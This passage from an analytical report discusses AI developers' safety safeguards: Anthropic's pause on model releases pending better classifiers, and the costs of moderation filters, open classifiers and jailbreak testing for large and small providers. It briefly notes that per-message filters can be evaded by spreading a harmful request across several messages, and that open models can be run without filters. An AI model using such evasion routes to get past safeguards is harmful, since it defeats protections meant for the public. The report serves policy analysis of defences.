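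This pause is separate from the six-week delay in the headline of Johnson's article. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the next model. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The release pause applies to models Anthropic has already trained and lasts until the classifiers improve.

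The pause is a change from the Fable 5 launch, when Anthropic relied on broad filters instead of waiting. Amodei doesn't say whether the latest classifiers miss too many attacks or block too many harmless requests. If they only blocked too much, Anthropic could have released the models with broad filters again, so the decision suggests it was worried about misses. It may also have decided that users wouldn't accept even broader filters.

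Anthropic held back its first Mythos-class models from general release for four months, from February to June 2026, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei believes Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He also says that competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology filters as a selling point against it.

Both claims come from an executive defending his company's record, and neither includes a figure for lost sales. Still, the commercial cost of a four-month delay is plausible because competitors are only months apart.

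Delaying a model's release also becomes less useful as competitors catch up. In October, about eight months after it first had Mythos-class models, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. During the first four of those months, Anthropic could give selected defenders a head start over attackers. Holding back a model of the same ability now would prevent much less harm, because attackers could use GLM-5.3 instead.

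### Who pays for developers' filters

Companies that build products on hosted models often need filters of their own. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service that scores content for harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual material, violence and advice on illegal acts. Its real-time blocks for GPT-5.6 don't cover most of these harms, for which it relies on the model's training instead. OpenAI pays for the computing, while the developer decides which scores are too high and handles complaints from users.

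Cloud companies usually charge for such filters. In December 2024, Amazon cut the price of the text filters in Bedrock Guardrails, its safety service, to $0.15 per 1,000 units of up to 1,000 characters each. That is about $0.60 per million tokens. The average exchange in Sharma and colleagues' sample from Claude.ai had roughly 80,000 characters, so filtering all of it at that price would cost about 1.2 cents. The burden depends on the price of the model:

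| Model's price per million tokens (input / output) | Model's charge for the exchange | Filter's charge | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $50, Fable 5's launch price | 22 cents | 1.2 cents | 5% |
| $1 / $5 | 2.2 cents | 1.2 cents | 54% |
| $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.22 cents | 1.2 cents | 540% |

A filter that adds little to the cost of using Fable would cost more than five times as much as the cheapest model in the table. Developers can reduce the charge by sending the filter only the latest message and answer, which might take four units and cost 0.06 cents, but the filter would then miss harmful requests that a user spreads across several messages.

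Developers can also run an open classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard or Llama Guard. The classifier is free, but they have to pay for the hardware and for someone to maintain it. This saves money only if they have enough traffic to keep the hardware busy.

### What smaller providers can afford

A small provider that runs its own model can afford many of the checks that large companies use. A probe adds little computation, and the instructions and software from Alfano and colleagues reduce the engineering work. The provider can send doubtful cases to an open classifier and rent hardware only for those cases.

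A small provider can't easily match the testing that larger companies do. On a service with a million exchanges a day, a $1 million search for jailbreaks would cost about 3.3 cents per exchange in the first month, more than the entire model charge in the second row of the table. A dedicated team that watches for jailbreak reports around the clock is just as hard to afford, because it costs the same whether it protects a thousand users or a hundred million. Small providers therefore depend on attacks and defences that larger companies publish.

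Many of them can use a simpler filter instead. A company whose product answers tax questions loses almost nothing by blocking all of virology.

That option is less useful to a small company that sells general access to a powerful open model. Its customers expect help with every subject and can move to another host if the filters interrupt them. Attackers with the hardware can also download the same model and run it without filters. The host's safeguards may still stop people who lack the money or skill to do that, but they protect far less than they would on a model that only its developer can run.
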